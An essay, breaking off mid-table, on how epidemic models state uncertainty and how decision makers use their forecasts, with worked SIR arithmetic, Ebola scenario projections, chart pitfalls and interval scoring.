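# The gap between epidemic models and human decision makers under uncertainty

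## What epidemic models deliver and why a gap to decision makers is claimed

An epidemic model is a set of equations or a simulation that computes how an infection spreads through a population. Health agencies use such models to estimate how many people will fall ill, how many hospital beds will be needed, and what effect closing schools or isolating patients would have. The estimates are uncertain, but decision makers have to act on them, often within days.

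Yanushkevich and Shmerko, engineers at the University of Calgary, argued in *On the Gap between Epidemiological Surveillance and Preparedness* (August 2020) that the handover from model to decision does not work. They wrote that a model's results go directly to human users, typically a group of experts, who get no help in reasoning about what the results imply. They saw a "technology gap" between the imperfect model and the "human expert's limitations to handle uncertainty provided by the model". Lai and Yanushkevich described the gap in almost the same words that month in *Machine Reasoning to Assess Pandemics Risks* (2020).

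Yanushkevich and Shmerko's claim of a gap has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is that epidemic models ignore how reliable the survey data and the tests are, leave out the supply of treatments and vaccines, and offer no analysis of causes. Readers can check for these omissions. The second is that the experts who receive the models' output cannot handle its uncertainty well enough to decide reliably. Yanushkevich and Shmerko assert this without having tested any experts.

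They also assume that the gap is technological. Their remedy is a decision aid (a procedure, display or program that turns model output into a form suited to a choice) that computes probabilities from a network of causes and effects. But model output can fail to inform a decision for reasons that no program would fix. The modeller may have left the uncertainty off the chart, or the official may have needed an answer to a different question. Modellers who complain of much the same gap tend to call it a communication problem. In *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models*, a group that had modelled COVID-19 wrote that charts for decision makers often reflected uncertainty poorly, and proposed a better chart. In *COVID-19 epidemic modelling for policy decision support in Victoria, Australia 2020–2021*, Scott, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2023) attributed the influence of their work to an organisational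 choice, which was to design the scenarios with the state government before key decisions. Whether the gap is technological therefore also needs testing.

### The basic model and its relatives

Most epidemic models descend from one that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It sorts a population of N people into three compartments: S people are susceptible, I are infectious, and R have recovered and are immune. Three equations give the rate at which each number changes:

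dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of contacts per day in which an infectious person would pass on the infection if the other person were susceptible, and γ is the daily recovery rate, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Only a fraction S/N of these contacts are with susceptible people and produce new cases. Using this fraction relies on the strong assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

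The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infectious person infects when the whole population is susceptible. In this model it equals β/γ. If β is 0.5 per day and an infection lasts five days (γ = 0.2), R₀ is 2.5. As fewer susceptible people remain, the average falls to R₀ × S/N, the effective reproduction number, and infections decline once it drops below 1. With an R₀ of 2.5, infections peak when 40% of the population is still susceptible.

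*Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic* (Zelner, Riou and colleagues, 2021) points out that modellers infer R₀ from case reports of doubtful quality and outside information, rather than measuring it directly as a property of the virus. Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow at the rate r = β − γ, where β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate, so R₀ = β/γ = 1 + r/γ. Modellers can estimate r from case counts, but they need other information to estimate γ. Growth of 10% a day fits an R₀ of 1.5 if people stay infectious for five days, and an R₀ of 2 if they stay infectious for ten.

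Models of this family are called compartmental models, and they output a curve showing the number of infections, hospital admissions or deaths on each future day. A deterministic version solves the equations and produces one curve for each set of inputs. A stochastic version draws infections and recoveries at random, so each run produces a different curve and the output is a set of curves.

Agent-based models drop the assumption of even mixing and simulate individuals. In Covasim, the model that Scott and colleagues used in Victoria, each simulated person has an age, a household and, depending on age, a school or workplace. Its typical output was the percentage of runs with a given outcome. In one analysis, from when Victoria was trying to eliminate the virus, light restrictions contained the outbreak in 94% of the runs in which the first case detected was also the first person infected.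 In September 2020, the team selected 1,000 runs that matched the epidemic so far and found that two more weeks of restrictions could more than halve the risk of a resurgence. The government kept the restrictions, citing this analysis among other evidence.

Statistical models fit a curve to past counts and extend it, without modelling how the disease spreads. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research institute, fitted a symmetrical bell curve to deaths. Deaths had risen fast nearly everywhere, so the curve's symmetry meant that they would also fall fast in the forecast. Zelner and colleagues recount that the institute predicted a much quicker decline than other groups did and later replaced the model with a partly compartmental one.

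### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast predicts what will happen given current conditions, while a scenario projection estimates what would happen if certain assumptions held. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in terms of probability. A good forecast combines every uncertainty, including what governments and the public will do, into one set of probabilities. A scenario projection gives probabilities that depend on its assumptions, and usually doesn't estimate how likely those assumptions are.

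In May 2026, for example, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or drug. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) simulated chains of infection from a single first case. They kept 500 runs that fitted an assumed number of deaths by 24 May, then projected each run to 22 August under four levels of isolation. When they assumed 50 deaths, 65% of runs reached 20,000 cases with 20% of patients isolated, 17% with 50% isolated, and 1% with 70% isolated. At 70% isolation, 94% of runs stayed below 10,000 cases.

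The overall probability that the outbreak would reach 20,000 cases is an average of these figures, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose an official gave 20% isolation a 50% chance, 50% isolation a 40% chance and 70% isolation a 10% chance. The probability would then be 0.5 × 65% + 0.4 × 17% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 39%, provided the assumption of 50 deaths was right. Runge and colleagues note that such weighting can turn scenario projections into a proper forecast if the scenarios span the important uncertainties and somebody is willing to supply the weights.

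According to the transcript of the CDC briefing, *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), Jason Asher, who heads the agency's forecasting centre, warned reporters: "A scenario is not a forecast. It is a planning tool." The Associated Press reporter then asked whether isolation was in fact at 20%. Satish Pillai, who led the agency's response, could give no percentage and said only that he believed it was towards the lower end. Asher himself spoke at one point of two in three "scenarios" exceeding 20,000 cases when he meant two in three simulations within one scenario. ABC News included the condition in its headline, *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026), which continued "without urgent public health measures", while Africanews ran *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases, CDC warns* (2026) and left the condition to the summary.

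The later case count does not show whether the projection was good. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 5,794 confirmed cases as of 26 August, four days after the projection ended. That count fits the 70% scenario well, but it also fits the 20% scenario, in which 15% of runs stayed under 10,000 cases. Confirmed cases are also fewer than actual cases. Without knowing how many patients went into isolation, we cannot tell which scenario to compare with the count.

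Terminology is part of the problem. At the workshop behind *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London complained that people use "forecasts" for several kinds of statement, including scenarios and "nowcasts" (estimates of the present situation). Agencies sometimes publish these different kinds together. *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* describes how Canada's public health agency accompanied its forecast of the current course of COVID-19 with scenarios in which restrictions were tightened or loosened.

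### Where the uncertainty comes from

Zelner and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty in a model's results. Chance variation, which they call stochastic uncertainty, remains even when the model and all its inputs are right. It matters most when cases are few. In the stochastic version of the model above, an outbreak that begins with one infectious person dies out by chance with probability 1/R₀, which is 40% for an R₀ of 2.5. Two countries can therefore import the same virus and have very different epidemics, so the difference alone does not show that one had better policies.

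Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values of a model's inputs. Mooring and colleagues did not know how many people had died by 24 May, so they ran the model for 50, 100 and 200 deaths. At 70% isolation, changing this one input from 50 to 200 raised the share of runs with at least 10,000 cases from 6% to 42%.

Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the model contains the right processes, and it is the hardest to express as a range. The same Ebola outbreak shows how badly a range can mislead on this point. Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, took the confirmed cases up to 14 July, 2,073 in all, and extended them to 14 January 2027 in three ways:

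| Method | Cases by 14 January 2027 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve (symmetrical slowdown) | 2,435 | 2,182–2,722 |
| Gompertz curve (slower, longer tail) | 3,508 | 3,049–4,110 |
| Straight line at the recent daily increase | 10,839 | none |

The two ranges do not overlap. Both came from reshuffling the scatter of past counts around each curve, a method that assumes the curve has the right shape, so neither range allows for the shape being wrong. The outbreak passed both ranges before the end of August. By 17 November WHO had counted 11,613 confirmed cases, more than the straight line gave for January. Mwenebitu and colleagues had warned that these were planning scenarios and not calibrated predictions. The data to mid-July were not enough to establish which course the outbreak would take. When they relaxed one constraint on a fourth, closely related curve, it fitted the past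 better and levelled off above 24,000 cases.

In *Challenges in estimation, uncertainty quantification and elicitation for pandemic modelling*, Swallow, Birrell and colleagues add two items to the list: observation error, which is error in the data themselves, and model discrepancy, which is the difference that remains between a model and reality even after the modeller has chosen the best structure and inputs. They warn that common fitting methods leave out model discrepancy, and that additional runs can then make matters worse by narrowing the stated uncertainty around a bad fit.

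### Checking a stated range

A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. Suppose a modeller makes ten week-ahead forecasts of hospital admissions, each with a 90% prediction interval, such as 200 to 400. If the modeller's probabilities are right, about nine of the ten outcomes should fall inside their intervals. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside. If only six do, coverage is 60% rather than 90%, and the intervals were probably too narrow.

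Ten forecasts are probably too few to show whether a forecaster's 90% intervals are well calibrated. Even if the intervals are exactly right, seven or fewer of the ten will contain the outcome about 7% of the time, and six or fewer about 1% of the time. These figures assume that misses are independent, which they seldom are in a single epidemic, because a model that misses the arrival of a new variant will keep missing for several weeks.

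Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance that admissions will exceed capacity, they should exceed it about 30% of the time. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. An interval from zero admissions to the entire population would contain every outcome but be useless to a hospital, so a fair score also has to reward narrow intervals. Scenario projections are harder to evaluate because an outcome can fall outside the interval either because the model was poor or because the assumed conditions never came about. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, a study of projections by many American teams, found that performance depended on both.

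### Three failures and three roles

Writers on this subject use "overconfidence" for at least three failures. In the strict sense, which Zelner and colleagues use, it means stating ranges that are too narrow, so that outcomes fall outside them more often than claimed. Writers also use it for over-reliance, which is giving a model's output more weight than its reliability warrants, and for under-use, which is giving it less.

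Overconfidence in a forecast and over-reliance on it can occur separately. Suppose the interval of 200 to 400 admissions is perfectly calibrated. A hospital manager who staffs for exactly 300 is over-relying on the forecast, even though the forecast is not overconfident. A manager who ignores it because earlier forecasts missed is under-using it. Wider intervals would correct a modeller's overconfidence, but they might also persuade the second manager that the model is uninformative. In *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies*, modellers observe that policymakers and journalists generally prefer a single "best guess", and that leaving out the range conveys false confidence. This could plausibly lead to over-reliance, but it is the modellers' impression of their audience, not a measurement.

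It also matters whether the failure lies with the modeller, the advising expert or the decision maker. The modeller builds the model and states its uncertainty. The advising expert interprets the output, usually together with other evidence and personal judgement. The decision maker chooses the measure and is accountable for it. Britain gave these roles to separate bodies during COVID-19. A modelling group, SPI-M-O, reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advised the government. SPI-M-O considered only epidemiology, not economics or behaviour, and did not recommend policies. Elsewhere one person may hold two roles. *The role of models in the covid-19 pandemic*, an account of a meeting in Israel, mentions a participant, Sprecher, who spoke both as a modeller and as a decision maker and whose task force's work directly affected policy at a medical centre.

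A modeller can fail by omitting a process or by stating ranges that are too narrow. An advising expert can receive a suitably wide range and pass on only the middle of it, or trust a hunch too much and override the model. A decision maker can treat a scenario as a forecast. But a decision maker who sets a projection aside because the measure it supports has too many drawbacks is not failing to handle uncertainty, since weighing those drawbacks is the decision maker's job. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* describes the common view that reporting uncertainty accurately maintains this division of labour between scientists and decision makers. The Calgary authors mostly use "experts" and "decision makers" interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell whose limitations their program should make up for.

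### What each kind of evidence can test

Mathematical theory and simulation can establish how uncertain a model's output has to be, even when the model is correct. They bear only on the half of the claim about models, not the half about people. Scoring forecasts against later events can show whether modellers' ranges are too narrow. Scoring experts' personal forecasts in the same way is the most direct test of whether experts are overconfident in the strict sense, although someone who forecasts badly may still make sensible decisions.

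Over-reliance and under-use require other methods, because detecting them depends on knowing how much weight the forecast deserved. In a controlled experiment, the researcher knows this because they set the forecast's reliability in advance, and they can vary how it is presented. However, the participants are often not officials, and their choices have no real consequences. Surveys and interviews can establish what actual officials received and what they wanted, but not whether they used what they received well. Records of real outbreaks cover real officials making consequential decisions, but they can't show what the same officials would have decided if they had seen a better chart.

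A demonstration of a decision aid can show that the program runs and produces sensible numbers. Lai and Yanushkevich gave such a demonstration, using data from a past COVID-19 outbreak aboard an American warship. To show that an aid helps, researchers would have to compare the decisions people make with and without it.

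## Theory and simulation: how small uncertainties become large ones

Infections multiply, so an error in the estimated rate of spread causes a growing error in the projected number of infections. The basic model shows how quickly that error grows, even when the model's structure is right and only one input is slightly wrong.

### The arithmetic of early growth

Early in an epidemic, when infections grow at the rate β − γ, the equation for infectious people is simply dI/dt = (β − γ)I. Let R now stand for the reproduction number β/γ instead of the number of recovered people. Then β − γ equals γ(R − 1), and the solution is

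I(t) = I₀ · exp(γ(R − 1)t)

where I₀ is the number of infectious people at the start and t is the time in days.

Suppose 100 people are infectious, an infection lasts five days (γ = 0.2), and a health ministry wants to know how many people will be infectious in 60 days. Then γt is 12. If R is 1.2, the exponent γt(R − 1) is 12 × 0.2 = 2.4, and about 1,100 people will be infectious. If R is 1.4, the exponent is 4.8, and about 12,200 people will be infectious. Each extra 0.1 in R multiplies the result by exp(1.2), or about 3.3.

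The errors are also lopsided. Suppose the best estimate of R is 1.3, but 1.2 and 1.4 are just as likely. The best estimate gives about 3,700 infectious people. The true number would be 2,600 lower if R is 1.2 and 8,500 higher if R is 1.4. The three results average about 5,600, so a modeller who reports only the result for the best estimate understates the average outcome.

In general, an error of ΔR in the reproduction number multiplies the forecast by exp(γtΔR). Over two weeks, an error of 0.1 changes the forecast by only about 32%. Because ΔR and t enter as a product, better data that halve the error in R only double the time over which a forecast keeps a given accuracy.

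The formula stops holding once a noticeable share of the population has been infected. With an R of 1.4, it implies about 42,000 infections by day 60. In a city of a million that is about 4% of people, which lowers R only to about 1.34. In a town of 50,000 it would be most of the inhabitants, and the formula is useless. The full model never has more than about 2,300 of them infectious at once. Running out of susceptible people therefore limits the error. In a fast, uncontrolled epidemic, the height of the peak hardly depends on the exact R₀. About 22% of the population is infectious at the peak if R₀ is 2.4, and 23% if it is 2.5. Small errors in R distort estimates of size most when R is close to 1, which is where partly successful control measures put it.

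The formula also assumes that contacts stay constant, and it gives an average that means little when only a handful of people are infectious.

### Hundreds of inputs

The models that governments use have many more inputs than β and γ. CovidSim, Imperial College London's simulation of individuals in their households, schools and workplaces, has 940. It helped turn the British government towards suppressing COVID-19 in March 2020. In 2021, researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań measured how far uncertainty in the model's inputs carried through to the number of deaths it predicted.

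They first cut the list to the 19 inputs that seemed to matter most, partly on the Imperial team's advice. They gave each a range drawn from data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely. Then they ran the code 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. One had an R₀ of 2.4 and restrictions that began when intensive-care admissions reached a low threshold. The other had an R₀ of 2.6 and a much higher threshold.

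The researchers measured the relative spread of inputs and outputs by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. This averaged about 20% for the inputs. For predicted deaths, it was 61% in the low-threshold scenario and 39% in the other, or about three times and twice the input spread. The low threshold meant stricter control, which reduced predicted deaths but made their number more uncertain relative to the mean.

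The threefold ratio compares the combined effect of 19 uncertain inputs with the average spread of a single input, so it does not mean that CovidSim triples any error in its inputs. Much of the increase could come simply from having many unknowns. For example, the product of nine independent quantities, each with a spread of 20%, has a spread of about 65%, even with no epidemic model involved.

Three inputs accounted for roughly half of the variance in deaths in the first scenario and two thirds in the second. One was the latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which mattered mainly early on. The other two were how much social distancing reduced contacts and how long people with symptoms took to start isolating. Both depend on how people behave under the measures, so laboratory studies of the virus could not have determined them.

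Imperial had published a single figure of 8,700 deaths for the low-threshold scenario. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that, with a small probability of five or six times as many. Even so, neither scenario's range captured Britain's actual deaths well. The simulated epidemics took off too slowly, probably because the real one had started earlier than Imperial assumed. Varying the 19 inputs could not correct for that because each scenario's starting conditions were fixed.

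### Why the peak is hard to call

Officials want to know when a growing epidemic will start to decline. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argued in *Predictability* that nobody can say precisely until it has happened. They added a lockdown to the basic model, in which susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, for instance because they have essential jobs or stop complying. In the long run, a share p/(p + q) of susceptible people remains outside confinement, and the reproduction number settles at R₀ × p/(p + q).

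This creates a threshold. With an R₀ of 2.5, the epidemic shrinks if fewer than 40% of susceptible people remain exposed. At 38%, R is 0.95 and, with a five-day infection, the number of infectious people falls by 45% in 60 days. At 42%, R is 1.05 and the number rises by 82%. The forecast is hard because growth slows in both cases while people are moving into confinement. A curve that has begun to bend may be approaching a peak or only settling into slower growth.

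Spain closed its schools on 11 March 2020 and locked down three days later. Castro and colleagues fitted their model to the daily case data up to 29 March. The model matched those data well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth, and it gave only a 26% chance that the measures would bring about a peak. Cases did peak, around 18 April. This doesn't refute the forecast, because a 26% chance is not a small one and because on 30 March the government also closed all businesses that did not provide key services, which the forecast did not take into account. Even after the peak, the plausible dates for active cases to drop below 1,000 spanned about three months.

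Bad data were not the main cause. The team generated clean data from the model, then refitted the model to only the growing phase. The possible trajectories still varied widely, and adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. In the simulated epidemic, the lockdown failed to control the spread, and the fit gave only a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. So with clean data, the direction was fairly clear in this instance, though the numbers were not. This is more encouraging than the paper's abstract, which answers the question in its title with "No, they can't." Castro and colleagues recommend giving probabilities of different outcomes, as weather forecasters do.

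They also warn against trying to solve this by making the model more detailed. The more inputs a model has, the more combinations of input values fit the same data, and these combinations can produce different forecasts.

### How a chart can hide the peak

To account for this uncertainty, a modeller runs the model many times with different inputs, then condenses hundreds of curves into one chart. The usual method treats each day separately. It ranks the runs by their value on that day and shades the band between, say, the 25th and 75th percentiles, which contains the middle half of the runs. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, showed that such a band systematically understates how high the individual curves go.

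Three invented runs are enough to see why. To keep the table short, it counts hospital admissions by week instead of by day.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 40 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Run B | 10 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Run C | 0 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Median | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 75th percentile | 25 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 25 |

All three runs peak at 100 admissions and differ only in when they peak. But the median never exceeds 40, and the 75th percentile (here halfway between the median and the highest value) never exceeds 70. This band would make a hospital that can admit 80 patients a week look safe, although it is overwhelmed in every run.

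The numbers in the bottom two rows are correct, but they describe what to expect in a particular week, such as week 3, when the chance of exceeding 80 admissions is only one in three. The hospital needs to know whether admissions will exceed 80 in at least one week, and the chance of that is 100%.

Juul and colleagues made the same point with an imaginary island of a million people who know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. The daily band suggests a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, but every simulated epidemic peaks above 4,000. They then checked 500 simulations of hospital admissions that they had helped produce for Denmark's COVID-19 response. If the curves never crossed, a quarter of the peaks would lie above the 75th percentile for their day. In the worst-case scenario, in which Danes stopped distancing, 67% did, compared with 54% under moderate assumptions and 38%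 in the best case.

They proposed two alternatives. A modeller can rank whole curves by how central they are and shade the area that the most central half covers, or count the runs in which a specified event occurs, such as at least 300 new patients a day for 20 days in a row. *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models*, written by modellers who had run into the problem in their own work, raises the concern that non-specialists would find the first kind of chart hard to interpret. It uses counting to compare two ways of imposing restrictions: on fixed dates, or whenever the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care reached a set trigger. The median curves for the two looked much alike, so an official who saw only the medians would not have known that the policies differed. But with 1,500 intensive-care beds available, demand exceeded capacity in 50% of the runs with fixed dates and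 in 70% of those with the trigger, though for a shorter time in the latter.

The modeller is responsible for this failure and can fix it with little extra work, because the runs already contain the information. Computation alone will not solve either of the next two problems.

### When people respond to the forecast

An epidemic forecast, unlike a weather forecast, may change what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it predicted and so invalidate itself. Later scholars replied that a forecaster could in principle account for people's reactions and find a forecast that comes true after they have heard it.

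Suppose a region would have 1,000 hospital admissions if nobody changed their behaviour, but publishing a forecast makes people more careful and prevents one admission for every two forecast. A forecast of 1,000 would then prevent 500 admissions and prove too high, while a forecast of 667 would prevent about 333, leaving 667 as forecast.

That works because the reaction is gradual. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a COVID-19 example in which no correct forecast exists. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. If the forecaster announces 90%, distancing follows and infections stay low, but if the forecaster announces 10%, nobody acts and infections soar.

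A conditional forecast avoids this problem. A scenario projection, for example, might predict many infections without distancing and few with it, and both predictions are right whatever policymakers do. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works when the forecast can influence infections only through the action it names. That condition is hard to meet in a real epidemic, because a frightening projection might keep people at home whether or not the government orders it, and then "without distancing" no longer describes a fixed situation.

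In *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Record and Pershing (2020) let the contact rate in the basic model fall as people learned of the danger. When people reacted to the current number of infections, the peak was about 8% lower than with no reaction. When they reacted to a forecast of the peak, it was about 12% lower, because the warning came earlier. An exaggerated forecast lowered the peak further and an underestimate raised it, but a population that reacted too slowly gained nothing from any forecast. The direction of the effect matters more than the percentages, which are only illustrative because Record and Pershing chose the reaction curve for its simplicity and used inputs equivalent to an R₀ of 10. If alarming forecasts save lives, people might want more from a forecaster than accuracy, and a forecast that prevents the outcome it predicted will look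 wrong afterwards. Record and Pershing raise the ethical question without settling it, and note that it becomes harder when trust in one forecast depends on those before it.

Researchers have better evidence on how people react to an epidemic than on how they react to forecasts of it. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted models to COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. In one model, transmission was constant. In three others, it fell as deaths rose, and each of these fitted the data better than the first in at least 18 of the 20 places.

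Compared with the best-performing alternative, the constant model underestimated R₀ in all 20 places, typically by about 1.3, and overestimated the share of people eventually infected, typically by three percentage points. It used one transmission rate for the entire wave, so the estimate fell between the fast spread before people reacted and the slow spread afterwards. Such a model could lead a government to underestimate a virus at the start, when action matters most, and to overestimate the total burden later. Pant and colleagues found the same two errors when they repeated the exercise with artificial data whose true values they knew, so faulty death counts cannot explain the errors.

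It is hard to build people's reaction into a model from the beginning because the reaction is hardest to estimate early on, when a forecast would be most useful. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) points out that early case counts contain little information about how strongly people will react, and that different assumptions about behaviour can fit the same data about equally well while implying different paths for the reproduction number.

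### Turning unknowns into tidy numbers

Every modeller has to make the unknowns manageable by highlighting some, ignoring others, and giving those that remain a precise numerical form. In *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, the philosopher Henrik Thorén and the mathematician Philip Gerlee call this "uncertainty domestication". A prediction interval then expresses only the uncertainty that remains after the modeller has chosen the model.

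A narrow interval may reflect a simple model rather than good knowledge of the epidemic. The same data constrain two inputs more tightly than ten, so a model with few inputs tends to give narrower intervals, whether or not it resembles the real epidemic.

A model's uncertainty interval can leave out the effects of new virus variants. Most short-term COVID-19 models assumed that the current variants would continue to circulate, because nobody could put sensible probabilities on mutations that had not yet happened. The alpha variant, which emerged in England in November 2020, was about 30% more transmissible, enough to turn a shrinking epidemic with an R of 0.9 into a growing one with an R of 1.17. Even a model based on perfect measurements of the older virus could have produced an interval that excluded this outcome.

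A model that includes many processes can also be badly wrong. An agent-based model of Sweden drew on at least eight fields, from demography to hospital logistics, and predicted 90,000 deaths by 1 June 2020 if the measures of early April continued. The actual toll by 1 June was about 6,000. Thorén and Gerlee suggest, as one of several possible explanations, that the model included too many poorly understood processes for any one team to judge. *Models and numbers* (Kaiser, Buklijas and Gluckman, 2021) draws a similar lesson from ecological modelling, that extra detail makes a model more reliable only if the added processes are essential, well understood and well estimated.

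A crude calculation can look as tidy as an elaborate one. Kaiser and colleagues give the example of the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States. The 1918 pandemic had killed about 500,000 Americans and the population had since doubled, so one could expect a million deaths. The arithmetic is sound, but it leaves out the most important question, whether the new virus would spread at all, and the virus did not spread.

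This problem could be seen as structural uncertainty under a new name, and statisticians can already treat that by adding a term for model discrepancy, which widens the range. Swallow and colleagues recommend doing so. But past data can't fully show how wrong a model will be in the future, and one method they describe sets the size of the term partly by asking the model's developers. The width of the final range then depends on how well the developers judge their own model's faults, and if they tend to be overconfident, the range will tend to be too narrow.

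Thorén and Gerlee accept that every model requires domestication, but they object that modellers often leave out things the decision depends on for reasons of their own, such as convenience or the limits of their discipline. A model of hospital demand may carefully treat R as uncertain but omit how well a hospital functions after weeks at its limit. The official answerable for the hospitals needs both, and a range for R does not reveal the omission. Thorén and Gerlee therefore want modellers and officials to work out together what the model should cover.

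### Wrong numbers, right ranking

Defenders of epidemic models reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that officials usually need to know which of several measures works best, rather than exactly how many people will fall ill. A model that gets the number of cases badly wrong may still rank the measures correctly.

Suppose measure A cuts the reproduction number by 30% and measure B cuts it by 20%. As before, 100 people are infectious at the start and each infection lasts five days. The table shows the number of infectious people after 60 days, calculated with the growth formula.

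| R without measures | With measure A | With measure B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 180 | about 1,100 |
| 2.0 | about 12,200 | about 134,000 |

Raising R from 1.5 to 2 multiplies the forecasts by 67 under A and by more than 120 under B. Yet A is better in both rows, and would be for any other value of R, because the error in R affects both options. Separate modelling teams have sometimes agreed on the ranking of measures while disagreeing about the numbers. The main message of Imperial's own CovidSim report was that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. The report did not claim to predict the death count.

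However, an error cancels out of the comparison only if it affects all the options alike. If A is the harsher measure and people comply with only half of it, A cuts the reproduction number by 15% and B is better. Two of the three inputs that dominated CovidSim's uncertainty described how well particular measures would work, so errors in them would not affect all the options alike. The ranking can also depend on which outcome one is trying to avoid. Restrictions imposed on fixed dates overwhelmed intensive care less often than restrictions imposed by a trigger, but for longer.

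A ranking also doesn't show whether a measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In the table, choosing A over B means about 900 fewer infectious people on day 60 if R is 1.5, and more than 120,000 fewer if R is 2. A government willing to close schools for the larger reduction might well not close them for the smaller one. To decide, it needs estimates of the size of the reduction, even though those estimates are uncertain.

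### What the mathematics leaves open about people

These results show that if the data determine R only to within 0.1, anyone who claims to know the number of infectious people in 60 days to within 20% is overconfident. They don't show that epidemiologists make this mistake, since epidemiologists may understand exponential growth well and widen their ranges accordingly.

Castro and colleagues remark that people commonly expect a model that reproduces the past to predict the future equally well. That would be a serious error, but the remark is only their impression, since they did not question anybody. Record and Pershing assumed a reaction to forecasts and computed its consequences. Pant and colleagues worked from death counts, and their models do not separate people who stayed home out of fear from people who were obeying an order. None of this tests the Calgary engineers' claim about experts,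 but it makes the claim more plausible by showing that the experts' task is difficult. They would have to notice lopsided errors, peaks that are not visible on the chart, and unknowns that are missing from the model.

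## Model forecasts scored against what happened

Modellers can allow for these difficulties by stating wide enough ranges. Readers can check whether they do, because since 2020 many teams have filed forecasts in public archives before anyone knew the outcomes. The largest archives belong to forecast hubs, which collect weekly predictions of the same quantities from separate teams, score them and combine them into an ensemble.

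### How to score a range

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the score that the American hubs use to reward narrow intervals as well as coverage. It builds on the interval score. Suppose an interval should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Then

interval score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

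Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each admission in the interval's width adds one point to the score, and each admission by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds ten.

Say a hospital's weekly admissions over ten weeks were 200, 240, 260, 280, 290, 310, 320, 340, 360 and 400. Three forecasters each gave the same 80% interval every week, with a median of 300.

| 80% interval | Outcomes inside | Width | Average penalty | Interval score | Weighted interval score |
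|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280–320 | 4 of 10 | 40 | 280 | 320 | 36.7 |
| 240–360 | 8 of 10 | 120 | 80 | 200 | 28.7 |
| 100–500 | 10 of 10 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 42.0 |

The narrow interval loses points through its misses and the wide one through its width. The interval with the right coverage does best.

The weighted interval score in the last column also takes the median into account. With K intervals, it is

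[½ × error of the median + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] / (K + ½)

The example has one interval (K = 1) and the median is wrong by 46 admissions on average, so the middle forecaster scores (23 + 20)/1.5, or 28.7. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub uses 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. The score is in the same units as the data, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe.

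Any such score depends on a choice about which errors matter. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the beds a hospital will need, when the actual number turns out to be 190. One forecast is centred on 60 beds with a wide spread, and the other on 80 with a narrower spread. The forecast of 60 gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, because its wide spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The forecast of 80 gets the better weighted interval score because it came closer, with 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better; figures from their 2022 *Correction*). A hospital would probably also prefer the forecast of 80, although even its 95th percentile was only 128 beds.

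### American forecasts of deaths

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. They compared 28 models at one to four weeks ahead. One of these was the hub's ensemble and another a naive baseline, which expects deaths to stay at last week's level and bases its range on past week-to-week changes. Here are six of the 28, with the weighted interval score expressed relative to the baseline:

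| Model | Relative score (lower is better) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
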